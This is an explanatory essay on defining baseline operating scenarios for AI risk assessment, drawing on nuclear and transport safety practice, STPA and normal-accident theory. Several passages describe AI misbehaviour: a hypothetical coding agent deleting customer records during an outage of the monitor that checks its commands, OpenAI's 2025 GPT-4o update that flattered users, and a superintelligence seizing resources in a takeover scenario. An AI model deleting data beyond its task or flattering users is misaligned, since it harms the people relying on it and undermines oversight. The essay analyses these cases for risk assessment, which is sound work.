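# Defining Baseline Operating Scenarios for AI Deployment Risk Assessment

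## What a baseline operating scenario is

A risk assessment describes what could go wrong with an activity, how likely each mishap is and how much harm it would do. Before assessors can list mishaps, they need a description of the activity going right, called the baseline operating scenario. It states who uses the system, what the system does, within which limits, and with which safeguards running. For example, a passenger lift's baseline might read "the car carries up to eight people between floors, and its doors stay shut while it moves". An overloaded car and a door that opens between floors both depart from this baseline. A very slow ride does not, although a hospital might well want its baseline to rule that out too.

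Companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) face the same task with less information, because one AI system may do thousands of different jobs for people its developer never meets. The concepts they need predate AI and come largely from nuclear risk analysis.

### Risk as a set of triplets

A widely used definition of risk comes from two engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk R is the whole set of answers:

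R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Each scenario on the list is a category of events. "Pipe break", in their example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Analysts should define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because the multiplication makes very different situations look the same. A 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $10, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. The textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* from TU Delft extends the point to whole systems: a single expected value cannot show whether the risk comes from many small scenarios or a few enormous ones. The full list of scenarios can show this. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting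 from the worst, gives the probability of losing at least any chosen amount. Kaplan and Garrick called the resulting plot the risk curve.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the name "risk triplet" in its *Draft Terms for Inclusion in RIDM Desktop Glossary*, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the idea to AI. There is some disagreement about what the triplets are. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists them as one of several ways to describe risk, none of which is risk itself. One of the alternatives it lists adds a term for the background knowledge behind the numbers, including a judgment of how strong that knowledge is. That seems an improvement where estimates rest on little experience, but the assessor still needs some account of what might happen.

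### The as-planned scenario

The 1981 definition has no symbol for the course of events in which nothing goes wrong, but Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, used S₀ for this "as planned" or "success" scenario. He said a risk assessment should begin with "a very clear description" of it. He also included S₀ in the complete set of triplets, which allows the as-planned scenario to have its own consequence.

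Kaplan pictured S₀ as a path through the set of conditions a system could be in. Every risk scenario Sᵢ follows that path until an initiating event diverts it. Further events then happen or fail to happen until the scenario reaches an end state. One initiating event can lead to many different sequences, which form a tree of scenarios.

Analysts can search for scenarios by working forwards from each initiating event, which produces an event tree, or backwards from an end state they fear to its causes, which produces a fault tree. They can also start in the middle and draw branches both ways. Kaplan also liked a trick from a Russian theory of invention, which is to ask, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?"

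All of these searches start from S₀ or use it as a reference, so the choice of S₀ determines what counts as a departure. In Kaplan's example, researchers give animals doses of a substance. He defined S₀ as "the animal remains healthy" and the risk scenario as "it gets sick". If he had defined S₀ as "the animal survives", the same mild illness would have counted as success instead of as a risk scenario.

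The conference chapter *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001) turns this dependence into a procedure. Hierarchical holographic modelling, Yacov Haimes's method, represents a system as a diagram of boxes. If the diagram depicts S₀, each box contains actions or results that success requires, so it also represents the scenarios in which one of them fails. Together, the failure scenarios from all the boxes make up the complete set of risk scenarios. On this account, an assessor who leaves a requirement out of S₀ also leaves out the scenarios in which it fails.

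*Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) concedes that different search methods can find different scenarios for the same problem. It proposes treating any list of scenarios as an approximation to a "true" set that belongs to the problem itself. This deals with differences between search methods but helps less with disagreement over S₀, because two teams with different ideas of success arguably have different problems, and so different true sets.

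Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accidents, complained that a finite list of scenarios could never cover an infinite number of possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category for every scenario nobody had thought of. Analysts estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. The category makes completeness uncertainty (uncertainty about scenarios that nobody has identified) an explicit part of the calculation. It does not protect against events that the assessors identified and included in S₀ as normal.

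### Initiating events, likelihoods and consequences

The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines an initiating event in a nuclear plant as one that disturbs steady operation and could lead to an undesired plant condition. The loss of a pump that feeds water to the plant is an example. The NRC also illustrates an accident sequence with a parachutist: she jumps from the aeroplane, the main parachute fails, the reserve fails, and she dies. The initiating event here is the jump, which makes sense if the baseline is steady flight. But if S₀ is a successful parachute jump, leaving the aeroplane is part of the plan, and the departure from S₀ begins when the main parachute fails.

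Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability, which are easy to confuse. A frequency is a count from repeated trials, real or imagined, such as two turbine trips a year at one power plant. A probability is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 0.9 that a particular mission to Mars will succeed. There are no repeated trials to count in this case because the mission happens only once. Aven and colleagues draw the distinction differently, because they also recognise a "frequentist probability", the share of cases in which an event would occur if the situation were repeated endlessly.

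Often the situation does repeat, but nobody has observed it for long enough to measure how frequently failures occur. For such cases, Kaplan prefers a "probability of frequency", in which analysts assign a probability to each of several possible frequencies. They might put 70% on fewer than one failure a year and 30% on one or more.

The consequence is the damage at the end of the scenario, and it need not be a single number. Kaplan's example is a fire or explosion that costs $100,000, injures two people, causes environmental problems and embarrasses the company. The damage may also grow over time, or its size may be uncertain.

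### Three things called "baseline"

The word "baseline" has other uses in risk work, and a hypothetical coding agent shows how much these uses differ. The agent is an AI system that takes a written request, reads a company's code, edits files, runs commands and proposes a finished change. One company uses it internally for 2 million tasks a year, or about 230 an hour around the clock. The annual number of tasks is the agent's exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which something could go wrong. A separate program, called a monitor, checks the agent's commands before they run and blocks those that break the company's rules. A human engineer reviews each change before it enters the live software.

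The operating baseline is S₀ for this agent, a written account of how those tasks should run and under what conditions. People decide what goes into it. An event outside it is a departure even if it happens every day.

A counterfactual baseline is the level of risk that would exist without the AI system. For the coding agent, it would be the rate at which the company would lose data or ship security holes if its engineers did the same work without the agent. Assessors compare this rate with the rate when the agent is used to find the risk that the agent adds. Similarly, when a nuclear plant operates with a temporary modification, the NRC compares the probability of core damage under the modification with a "baseline core damage probability". In AI the comparison is often only implied, for example by the word "increase". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one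 developer's thresholds, which concern capabilities that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm".

A statistical baseline is a record of usual behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute, defines "baselining" as monitoring resources to learn their typical patterns of use, so that significant deviations can be detected. The company's security team might find that the agent usually opens about 40 files per task, and set an alert for any task in which it opens 4,000 or more.

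These baselines can give conflicting results for the same event. Suppose the agent copies passwords into its log files on a tenth of all tasks. A detector trained on those logs will treat this as typical, although any sensible S₀ forbids it. A planned yearly overhaul that touches every file in the company will trigger the detector, although S₀ allows it. A bug that the agent ships departs from S₀, but the agent may add no risk of that kind if human engineers would have shipped just as many bugs.

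### Two baselines for one coding agent

The company could describe normal operation in at least two ways. Baseline A assumes that the monitor always works:

> An employee assigns a task, and the agent works with only the permissions the task needs. The monitor checks every command and blocks every forbidden one. An engineer reviews the change and approves it only if it is sound.

Baseline B does not:

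> An employee assigns a task to an AI agent, which works with only the permissions the task needs. A monitor checks the agent's commands, but it may go offline for up to 30 minutes and occasionally lets a forbidden command through. During an outage, the agent can read files but cannot change them. Engineers can undo the damage from a missed command within a day. An engineer reviews the agent's change and approves it only if it is sound.

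Working through each description line by line, and asking how each line could fail, gives two different lists of scenarios.

| Event | Under baseline A | Under baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor goes offline for 20 minutes | Departure | Normal operation |
| Monitor lets a forbidden command through | Departure | Normal operation, if engineers undo the damage within a day |
| Outage lasts longer than 30 minutes | Same scenario as a short outage | Departure |
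| Agent can still change files during an outage | No entry of its own | Departure |
| Backups fail after a missed command | No entry of its own | Departure |
| Agent receives more permissions than the task needs | Departure | Departure |
| Engineer approves a faulty change | Departure | Departure |

Suppose the monitor goes offline for 20 minutes and the agent, still able to change files, deletes a table of customer records. Under A, the scenario starts with the outage. The assessors would want to know how often the monitor fails, and the obvious remedy is a more reliable monitor. Under B, the outage is part of normal operation, and the scenario starts when the agent keeps its ability to change files. The assessors would estimate how often the restriction on file changes fails, and they would probably spend the money on fixing it.

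A is the stricter baseline if assessors read it as a list of things that must happen, because every outage then counts as a departure. But they can easily misread the sentence about the monitor as a fact they may take for granted. If they do, they will never ask what happens when the monitor fails, and their analysis will omit the night-time deletion.

B has the opposite weakness, since it counts some failures as normal operation. If a missed command sends customer data outside the company, engineers may restore every file within a day, but the data will still have leaked. Under B as written, that day could count as normal. The company would have to tighten the wording or, as Kaplan allows, record the harm as a consequence of S₀ itself.

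B is still the better starting point for a monitor that has outages. Nuclear analysts work to a standard that the NRC calls "as-built as-operated", meaning that the model should match the plant's current design, procedures and performance data, and analysts should update it when the plant changes. Unlike A, which describes the monitor the company hoped to have, B can describe the one it runs, provided somebody has checked that outages end within 30 minutes and that the agent cannot change files during them.

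## How nuclear and transport assessments separate normal from off-normal

The coding agent's company has to decide whether a 20-minute monitor outage is normal. Nuclear engineers have made the same kind of decision about pumps that stop, power lines that go down and fuel casks that fall over, and their regulators have published detailed rules. The rules classify an event by design intent, meaning whether it is part of how people planned to run the system, and by expected frequency. The two criteria usually give the same result, since people tend to plan for what happens often, but some unintended events are also frequent.

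### Plant states in a nuclear reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many countries use in their own regulations. Designers who follow them sort a nuclear power plant's conditions into "plant states". Normal operation and anticipated operational occurrences are operational states, while design basis accidents and design extension conditions are accident conditions.

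Several barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the fuel material itself, the metal cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment building. The consequences designers may tolerate in each state therefore include barrier damage as well as radiation doses. The doses in the table below, in millisieverts (mSv), are example targets for designers, not legal limits. The general limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, similar to a typical dose from natural background radiation.

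| Plant state | Example | Indicative frequency per year | Tolerated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Start-up, full power, refuelling | None given | No barrier fails, apart from minor leaks; about 0.1 mSv a year |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | One main feedwater pump stops | More than 1 in 100 | No barrier fails, apart from minor leaks; about 0.1 mSv in the year after the event |
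| Design basis accident | A steam pipe breaks | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million | Limited fuel damage; a few mSv; no emergency action outside the site |
| Design extension condition without significant fuel degradation | The grid and the emergency generators both fail | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Similar to the least likely design basis accidents |
| Design extension condition with core melt | The core loses its cooling and melts | Less than 1 in 1 million | Containment holds; emergency measures stay limited in area and duration |

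The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) defines normal operation as operation "within specified operational limits and conditions". Normal operation has no frequency because it is defined by these limits. It includes generating electricity at full power, starting the reactor, changing its output, shutting it down, refuelling it and opening it for maintenance, as long as the plant stays within the limits for each activity. Analysts must also show that the plant can stay within the limits while it moves from one activity to another.

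Each of these operating modes needs its own search for initiating events. When a pump fails during maintenance, some automatic safety systems may be off, several instruments out of service and the containment open. At full power, the safety systems and instruments would be working and the containment would be closed. The as-planned scenario for a power plant is therefore a collection of plans, one for each mode, and an assessment that starts only from full power will miss accidents that begin in the other modes.

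### Where an anticipated event becomes an accident

An anticipated operational occurrence is a departure from normal operation that operators should expect at least once in the plant's life. The IAEA's definition also requires that the plant's design prevent the event from causing significant damage to safety equipment or leading to an accident. So if engineers found that a common pump failure damaged the reactor, they would have to change the design.

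The verbal definition and the number do not quite match. An event with a frequency of 1 in 100 per year would happen at least once in about 45% of reactors that run for 60 years. A regulator who oversees 100 such reactors would see it about once a year, so it would seem less rare to the regulator than to someone who runs a single reactor.

Design basis accidents are mostly less frequent and more serious than anticipated occurrences. For example, the IAEA lists the failure of one main coolant pump as an anticipated occurrence and the failure of all of them as a design basis accident. Designers assume that such accidents will happen when deciding what the safety systems must be able to do, though they do not necessarily expect to see one.

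Frequency is the main basis for this boundary, but the IAEA calls its numbers "qualitative indicators rather than rigid limits". A sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes may happen less than once in a million years, which would put it outside the range for design basis accidents, but designers have traditionally included it. The IAEA says they do so because the break represents a type of accident the reactor needs protection against, and that they should drop it only after carefully analyzing its contribution to the total risk.

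Classifications can also differ between documents. An emergency cooling system can start when it isn't needed and pump extra water into the reactor. The IAEA gave this as an example of a design basis accident in 2016 but listed it as an anticipated occurrence in 2019. Both lists are only indicative, because the right category depends on the reactor. The category matters to designers because the example dose targets are about 0.1 mSv for an anticipated occurrence and a few mSv for a design basis accident.

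Analysts usually classify events in groups that threaten the same safety functions and need the same equipment to control them. "Loss of main feedwater", for instance, can include one pump stopping, all the pumps stopping, and a pipe break that operators can isolate. The IAEA recommends giving the group the frequency of its most frequent member and analysing a scenario at least as severe as its worst member. This is deliberately cautious, since a rare pipe break has to meet the standard for a common pump failure in the same group.

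### Where the design basis ends

Design basis accidents and design extension conditions differ mainly in which equipment still works. The safety systems designed for a design basis accident can control it, whereas a design extension condition is either too severe for those systems or involves several failures that disable them. Frequency cannot separate the two categories because their frequency ranges overlap.

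A nuclear plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid can end up in different plant states, depending on what else fails. A plant running at power is in normal operation. If a storm cuts its grid connection, this is an anticipated operational occurrence, and the emergency generators should start and keep the cooling equipment running. If the generators fail too, the plant is in a station blackout, which is a design extension condition. If the blackout lasts long enough for the core to lose its cooling and melt, it becomes a design extension condition with core melt.

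The IAEA treats storms, floods and earthquakes as hazards that put loads on equipment, not as plant states. The initiating event is whatever failure those loads cause. Analysts could not tell from the entry "storm" alone which equipment remained available. They still have to look for damage that one hazard does in several places, including damage to several reactors on the same site.

The category also determines how pessimistic the calculations have to be. For a design basis accident, analysts typically choose unfavourable starting conditions and assume that some safety equipment is unavailable, to leave a margin for error. For design extension conditions, the IAEA allows best estimates throughout. Moving an accident from the first category to the second can therefore make a design look better on paper without any change to the plant, so regulators have good reason to ask why an event is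 in its category as well as whether it meets the criteria.

The IAEA says that, in principle, an event belongs among the design extension conditions only if considering it leads designers to add equipment or hold existing equipment to a higher standard. It also says that a low estimated frequency of core melt is no reason to leave the containment unprotected against a melt.

### Frequency bands for advanced reactors

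US guidance for advanced reactors gives frequency a larger role. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote the guidance known as NEI 18-04 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as their coolant. It sorts event sequences into three bands according to their average estimated frequency:

| Category in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
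| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 |

The lower bound is usually written as 5 × 10⁻⁷. The bands do not overlap, so an estimate places an event in one category without a separate judgment about which equipment failed. This makes classification more consistent but also more dependent on the estimate.

An event's category also depends on whether its frequency is counted per reactor or per plant. A plant-year covers the whole plant, which may have several small reactors. Suppose a plant has four, and each has a 1 in 250 chance per year of a certain fault. The fault is a design basis event if counted per reactor, but its frequency for the whole plant is about 1 in 60 per year, which makes it an anticipated occurrence. Both calculations are correct, but people who live near the plant are exposed to all four reactors.

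### Spent fuel in dry storage

Used reactor fuel stays radioactive and hot for years. Once it has cooled enough, operators can seal it in metal canisters and put these inside heavy concrete or metal structures. Many of these structures have vents that let air carry the heat away. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Spent Fuel Dry Storage Systems and Facilities* (2020) tells the regulator's staff how to review the safety analysis for such a system. The plan divides events into normal, off-normal and accident conditions.

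Normal conditions include intended operations, planned events and environmental conditions reasonably expected to occur often. The equipment must remain fully functional throughout. Off-normal events occur with "moderate frequency" but not regularly. They may force operators to stop work temporarily, but they must not permanently reduce the equipment's ability to do its job. Accident conditions are more extreme and include natural disasters as well as failures.

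A cask is in a normal condition when it stands on its concrete pad with air flowing freely through its vents. Debris blocking some of the vents is an off-normal event. The company applying for approval has to calculate how hot the important parts would become with the hottest fuel the design allows, and show that they would stay below their critical temperature limits for an extended period. The NRC also expects the company to estimate how much radiation a worker would receive while clearing the debris. This dose is easy to overlook because the blockage itself may not release any radioactive material.

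A cask tipping over counts as an accident, and the company has to analyse it even if nobody can identify a cause. The NRC calls this a "non-mechanistic event". In one accepted calculation, the cask starts balanced on a lower corner, with no initial speed, and falls onto the surface below. Analysts work out the forces on the cask and whether the fuel inside has moved or broken. Unlike Kaplan's scenarios, this one has no initiating event, so analysts have no frequency to calculate. It is on the list of accidents because reviewers want to know what the cask can withstand.

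The NRC expects some off-normal events to happen about once a year. Its examples include the failure of a single active component, a valve that opens by itself, a power cut of less than eight hours, a minor leak, and an operator error that is later corrected. The safety analysis therefore has to allow for human error in a working facility.

No one plans the weather, so assessments have to separate normal temperatures from off-normal ones by how often they occur. The NRC gives 24 °C as a typical annual average for facilities it has approved, and −40 °C and 52 °C as off-normal extremes it has accepted. Accident temperatures are higher. Because off-normal temperatures are more likely than accident temperatures, the materials must stay within their normal limits at off-normal temperatures too.

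In dry storage, classification also affects dose limits and fuel retrieval requirements. The yearly dose limit covers normal operations and off-normal events together, so a facility that uses most of its allowance in normal operation has little left for off-normal events. Accidents have a separate limit. The NRC requires operators to be able to retrieve the fuel readily under normal and off-normal conditions, but not under accident conditions. For both requirements, the boundary between off-normal events and accidents matters more than the one between normal and off-normal events.

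### Spent fuel on the road

The word "normal" has a different meaning for fuel in transport than for fuel on site. The IAEA's transport regulations distinguish routine, normal and accident conditions. Routine conditions are free of incidents, while normal conditions include minor mishaps, such as rough handling or a short fall. The regulations specify a 0.3-metre drop to represent normal conditions for a very heavy cask. The tests for accident conditions include a 9-metre drop and a 30-minute fire at 800 °C.

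A cask that slips from a crane and falls a few centimetres is still in normal conditions of transport, although its journey is no longer incident-free. Reviewers of a storage facility would probably call a similar mishap off-normal. An assessor who borrows "normal" from one field for use in another can easily move small accidents into or out of the baseline without noticing.

The NRC's *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (2014) assesses routine transport separately from accidents because the two harm people in different ways. A cask's shielding does not stop all the radiation from the fuel, so every journey exposes people to a little radiation even if nothing goes wrong. The main uncertainty is the size of the dose. For an accident, analysts also have to estimate how likely a crash is to be severe enough to release radioactive material, and how much would escape.

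The NRC found that the risk from routine radiation is a small fraction of the risk from natural background radiation, and that the risk from accidental releases is several orders of magnitude lower. Nearly all of the calculated radiation risk therefore comes from journeys that go as planned, and an assessment that listed only departures from the plan would omit most of the risk. Kaplan avoids this mistake by allowing the as-planned scenario to have its own consequence.

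Separate figures also make it easier to see which estimates are stable. The NRC's 1977 assessment of the transport of radioactive material gave routine doses similar to the 2014 figures, since the regulations had hardly changed. The estimated risk from accidental releases, however, fell by a factor of roughly 100,000, which the NRC attributes to better analytical tools, better data and less uncertainty. The lower estimate is reassuring about spent fuel, but it also shows how much an estimate of rare accidents can change while the activity itself stays much the same.

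### A fault that happens every month

The IAEA lists a reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction under normal operation, even though it happens only once in the reactor's life. It gives minor leakage from a radioactive waste system as an example of an anticipated occurrence, which falls outside normal operation. A small pipe leak in that system would be classified this way even if it happened about once a month and engineers repaired it each time, because frequency does not decide what counts as normal.

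The IAEA's categories define normal operation by intent, expressed as operating limits, and use frequency mainly to classify events outside those limits. Anticipated operational occurrences have a minimum frequency but no maximum, so an event that happens 12 times a year can still be classed as one rather than as normal operation.

The monthly leak is harder to place under the NRC's definitions for dry storage. It does not look normal, because it is neither intended nor planned, but it occurs regularly, and off-normal events do not. Off-normal seems the better choice, because equipment must remain fully functional under normal conditions and a leaking pipe is not. This classification is also more useful, because the company must then describe what causes the leak, how staff would detect it, what harm it would do and how they would fix it. The company could avoid answering those questions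 if it called the leak normal because everybody was used to it.

Intent alone is also not enough to separate normal from off-normal. If each leak gave a nearby resident a dose of 0.1 mSv, the example target for an anticipated occurrence, every leak would meet the target, but 12 leaks in a year would add up to 1.2 mSv, more than the general public limit of 1 mSv a year. A target for a single event works only if the event is rare. The dry storage rule handles repeated faults better because it adds the doses from off-normal events to those from normal operations and compares the total with a yearly limit.

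The operator could legitimately make some leakage normal by changing the plant, but not by changing the label alone. The IAEA's example criteria allow "minor operational leakages" even in normal operation. Engineers might add a tank to collect the liquid, an alarm to measure the flow, and a leakage limit above which they must shut the system down. If tests showed that these measures worked, a leak below the limit would be part of planned operation, and a leak above it or a failed alarm would be a departure from it.

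## Harm that occurs when nothing goes wrong

A leak below its limit and an uneventful shipment of spent nuclear fuel both count as normal, yet both expose people to some radiation. A system's plan can include such harm, and following it can also cause harm that the planners never considered.

### An update that made a chatbot too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but reported no injuries. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

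OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

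The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the favourable results.

Whether the update was normal operation depends on how the as-planned scenario, S₀, is defined. If S₀ is "the model passes its launch tests and users like it", the update was normal. But OpenAI explicitly discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. By that standard, the update was outside S₀ from its first day. Willison (2025), a software developer outside the company, took a similar view when he compared OpenAI's account to an outage report for a "personality bug".

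The second reading is more convincing, because OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy before the event. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a system can cause harm while working as designed. It is better evidence that a company can define normal operation in one document and test for only part of it. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch.

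A milder version of the same behaviour would be harder to call a fault. OpenAI wants its model to be supportive, but it conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that qualities like this can have unintended side effects. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If supportive replies led 1 in 100,000 of them to make a bad decision, that would be 5,000 bad decisions a week, and probably none of the conversations would look like an incident.

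### Small harms that add up

Those 5,000 decisions might be unrelated, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers what could happen if small harms interact. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writers on AI have imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by a single abrupt event such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh also describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up.

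Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and widespread distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack is the trigger, but it does so much damage because these earlier problems had already built up.

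Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the world could not recover. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She accepts that the complexity is real, and says researchers should therefore build monitoring systems and simulations to look for early warning signs. She does not estimate how likely an accumulative catastrophe is or where the critical thresholds lie.

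The scenario also includes cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so only part of it concerns harm without failure. However, job losses and mass surveillance could come from systems that do exactly what their customers bought them to do. A company would not discover the combined effect of these systems by studying its own product. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Companies could still report their own contributions, just as a power station can measure its emissions without calculating its share of global warming.

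### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal" in another sense. He called accidents normal if the way a system is built makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. A *Book Review* of his work quotes his explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

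Perrow thought two characteristics make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means its parts can affect each other in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which means a problem in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* gives the example of two failures that start a fire and silence the alarm.

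Adding safety devices can make this worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

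Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow's view too pessimistic. They agree with him about the dangers of backup devices, but point out that designers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Designers can also limit the damage from accidents they have not predicted, as lifeboats do regardless of why a ship is sinking.

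Perrow was mostly writing about combinations of failures, and the zirconium did break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part did what its designers had specified. The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software was supposed to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals in these sensors. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody included them in the software requirements. According to the handbook, the software responded to one by shutting the engines down about 40 metres above the surface.

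A less serious example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, so it disabled the cars when the ferry moved, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

One could reply that the design went wrong in both cases. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) attributes to Leveson the view that engineers should build in controls for every hazard, so an accident always reveals a design error. This seems right, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to find the error beforehand. An assessor who asks how each step of the lander's planned descent could fail would consider a leg that jams while unfolding, but could easily miss the danger from legs that unfold successfully.

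### How STPA finds hazards without a list of failures

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first identify losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as deaths, pollution or a leak of sensitive information. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For example, two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard even if they don't collide.

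Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands each controller can give and what feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, software or an organisation. For each command, the analysts look for cases in which it would create a hazard, which they call "unsafe control actions". Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The coding agent's monitor could produce all four.

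| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic aircraft brakes | Monitor of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | No braking after landing | No block on a command that deletes customer records |
| The controller acts when it should not | Braking during a normal take-off | A block halfway through a database move, after the agent has deleted the original |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too long after touchdown | A block after the command has already run |
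| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | A temporary lock on a file ends while engineers are still repairing it |

The same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, therefore includes the context as one of the five parts of an unsafe control action, along with the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe and the resulting hazard.

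Analysts wait until this point to ask why the unsafe action might happen. A component may have failed, but the requirements may also be wrong, or the controller may have an inaccurate model of the situation. Thomas (2024) applies this to the Mars lander, where the unsafe control action is the computer disabling the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air. This is obviously dangerous, so analysts could identify it without knowing anything about the legs. They would then look for anything that could make the computer register a landing too early, which could lead them to the false signals.

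The coding agent's interrupted database move shows how harm can occur even when the agent and the monitor both work as intended. Suppose company rules forbid copying customer records in bulk, and an employee asks the agent to move a table of them. The agent deletes the original table before loading the copy, and the monitor correctly blocks the load, so the records are lost. An assessor who asked only how the monitor could fail would miss this scenario.

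*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, though, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

STPA can also miss harm from normal operation. Leveson and Thomas do not count a condition as a hazard if the system must normally be in it to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, for example, because an airline cannot operate without it. By the same logic, "the cask emits some radiation" would not be a hazard for a company that transports spent fuel. Analysts could list "the dose exceeds the limit" instead, but they would then leave out doses below the limit. They can also miss harm through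 their initial choice of losses. If they listed only physical injury and data leaks for GPT-4o, they would have no reason to examine flattery.

### When the abnormal becomes normal

A baseline can also become unsafe because people gradually change how they work. On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had already found damaged rings after several earlier flights.

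In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the accident the "normalisation of deviance". The booster joints were not designed to sustain O-ring damage. But each time a Shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more confident that the joints could tolerate the damage, and they came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following NASA's procedures.

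Their confidence rested on little evidence. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a more general version of this process. Competition pushes organisations towards cheaper ways of working, and employees look for easier ones. Each change may seem harmless, but together they move the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation, which people may not notice until they cross it. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift, which shows that the explanation is coherent. But the simulation is built on Rasmussen's own ideas, so it is weak evidence that real organisations behave this way.

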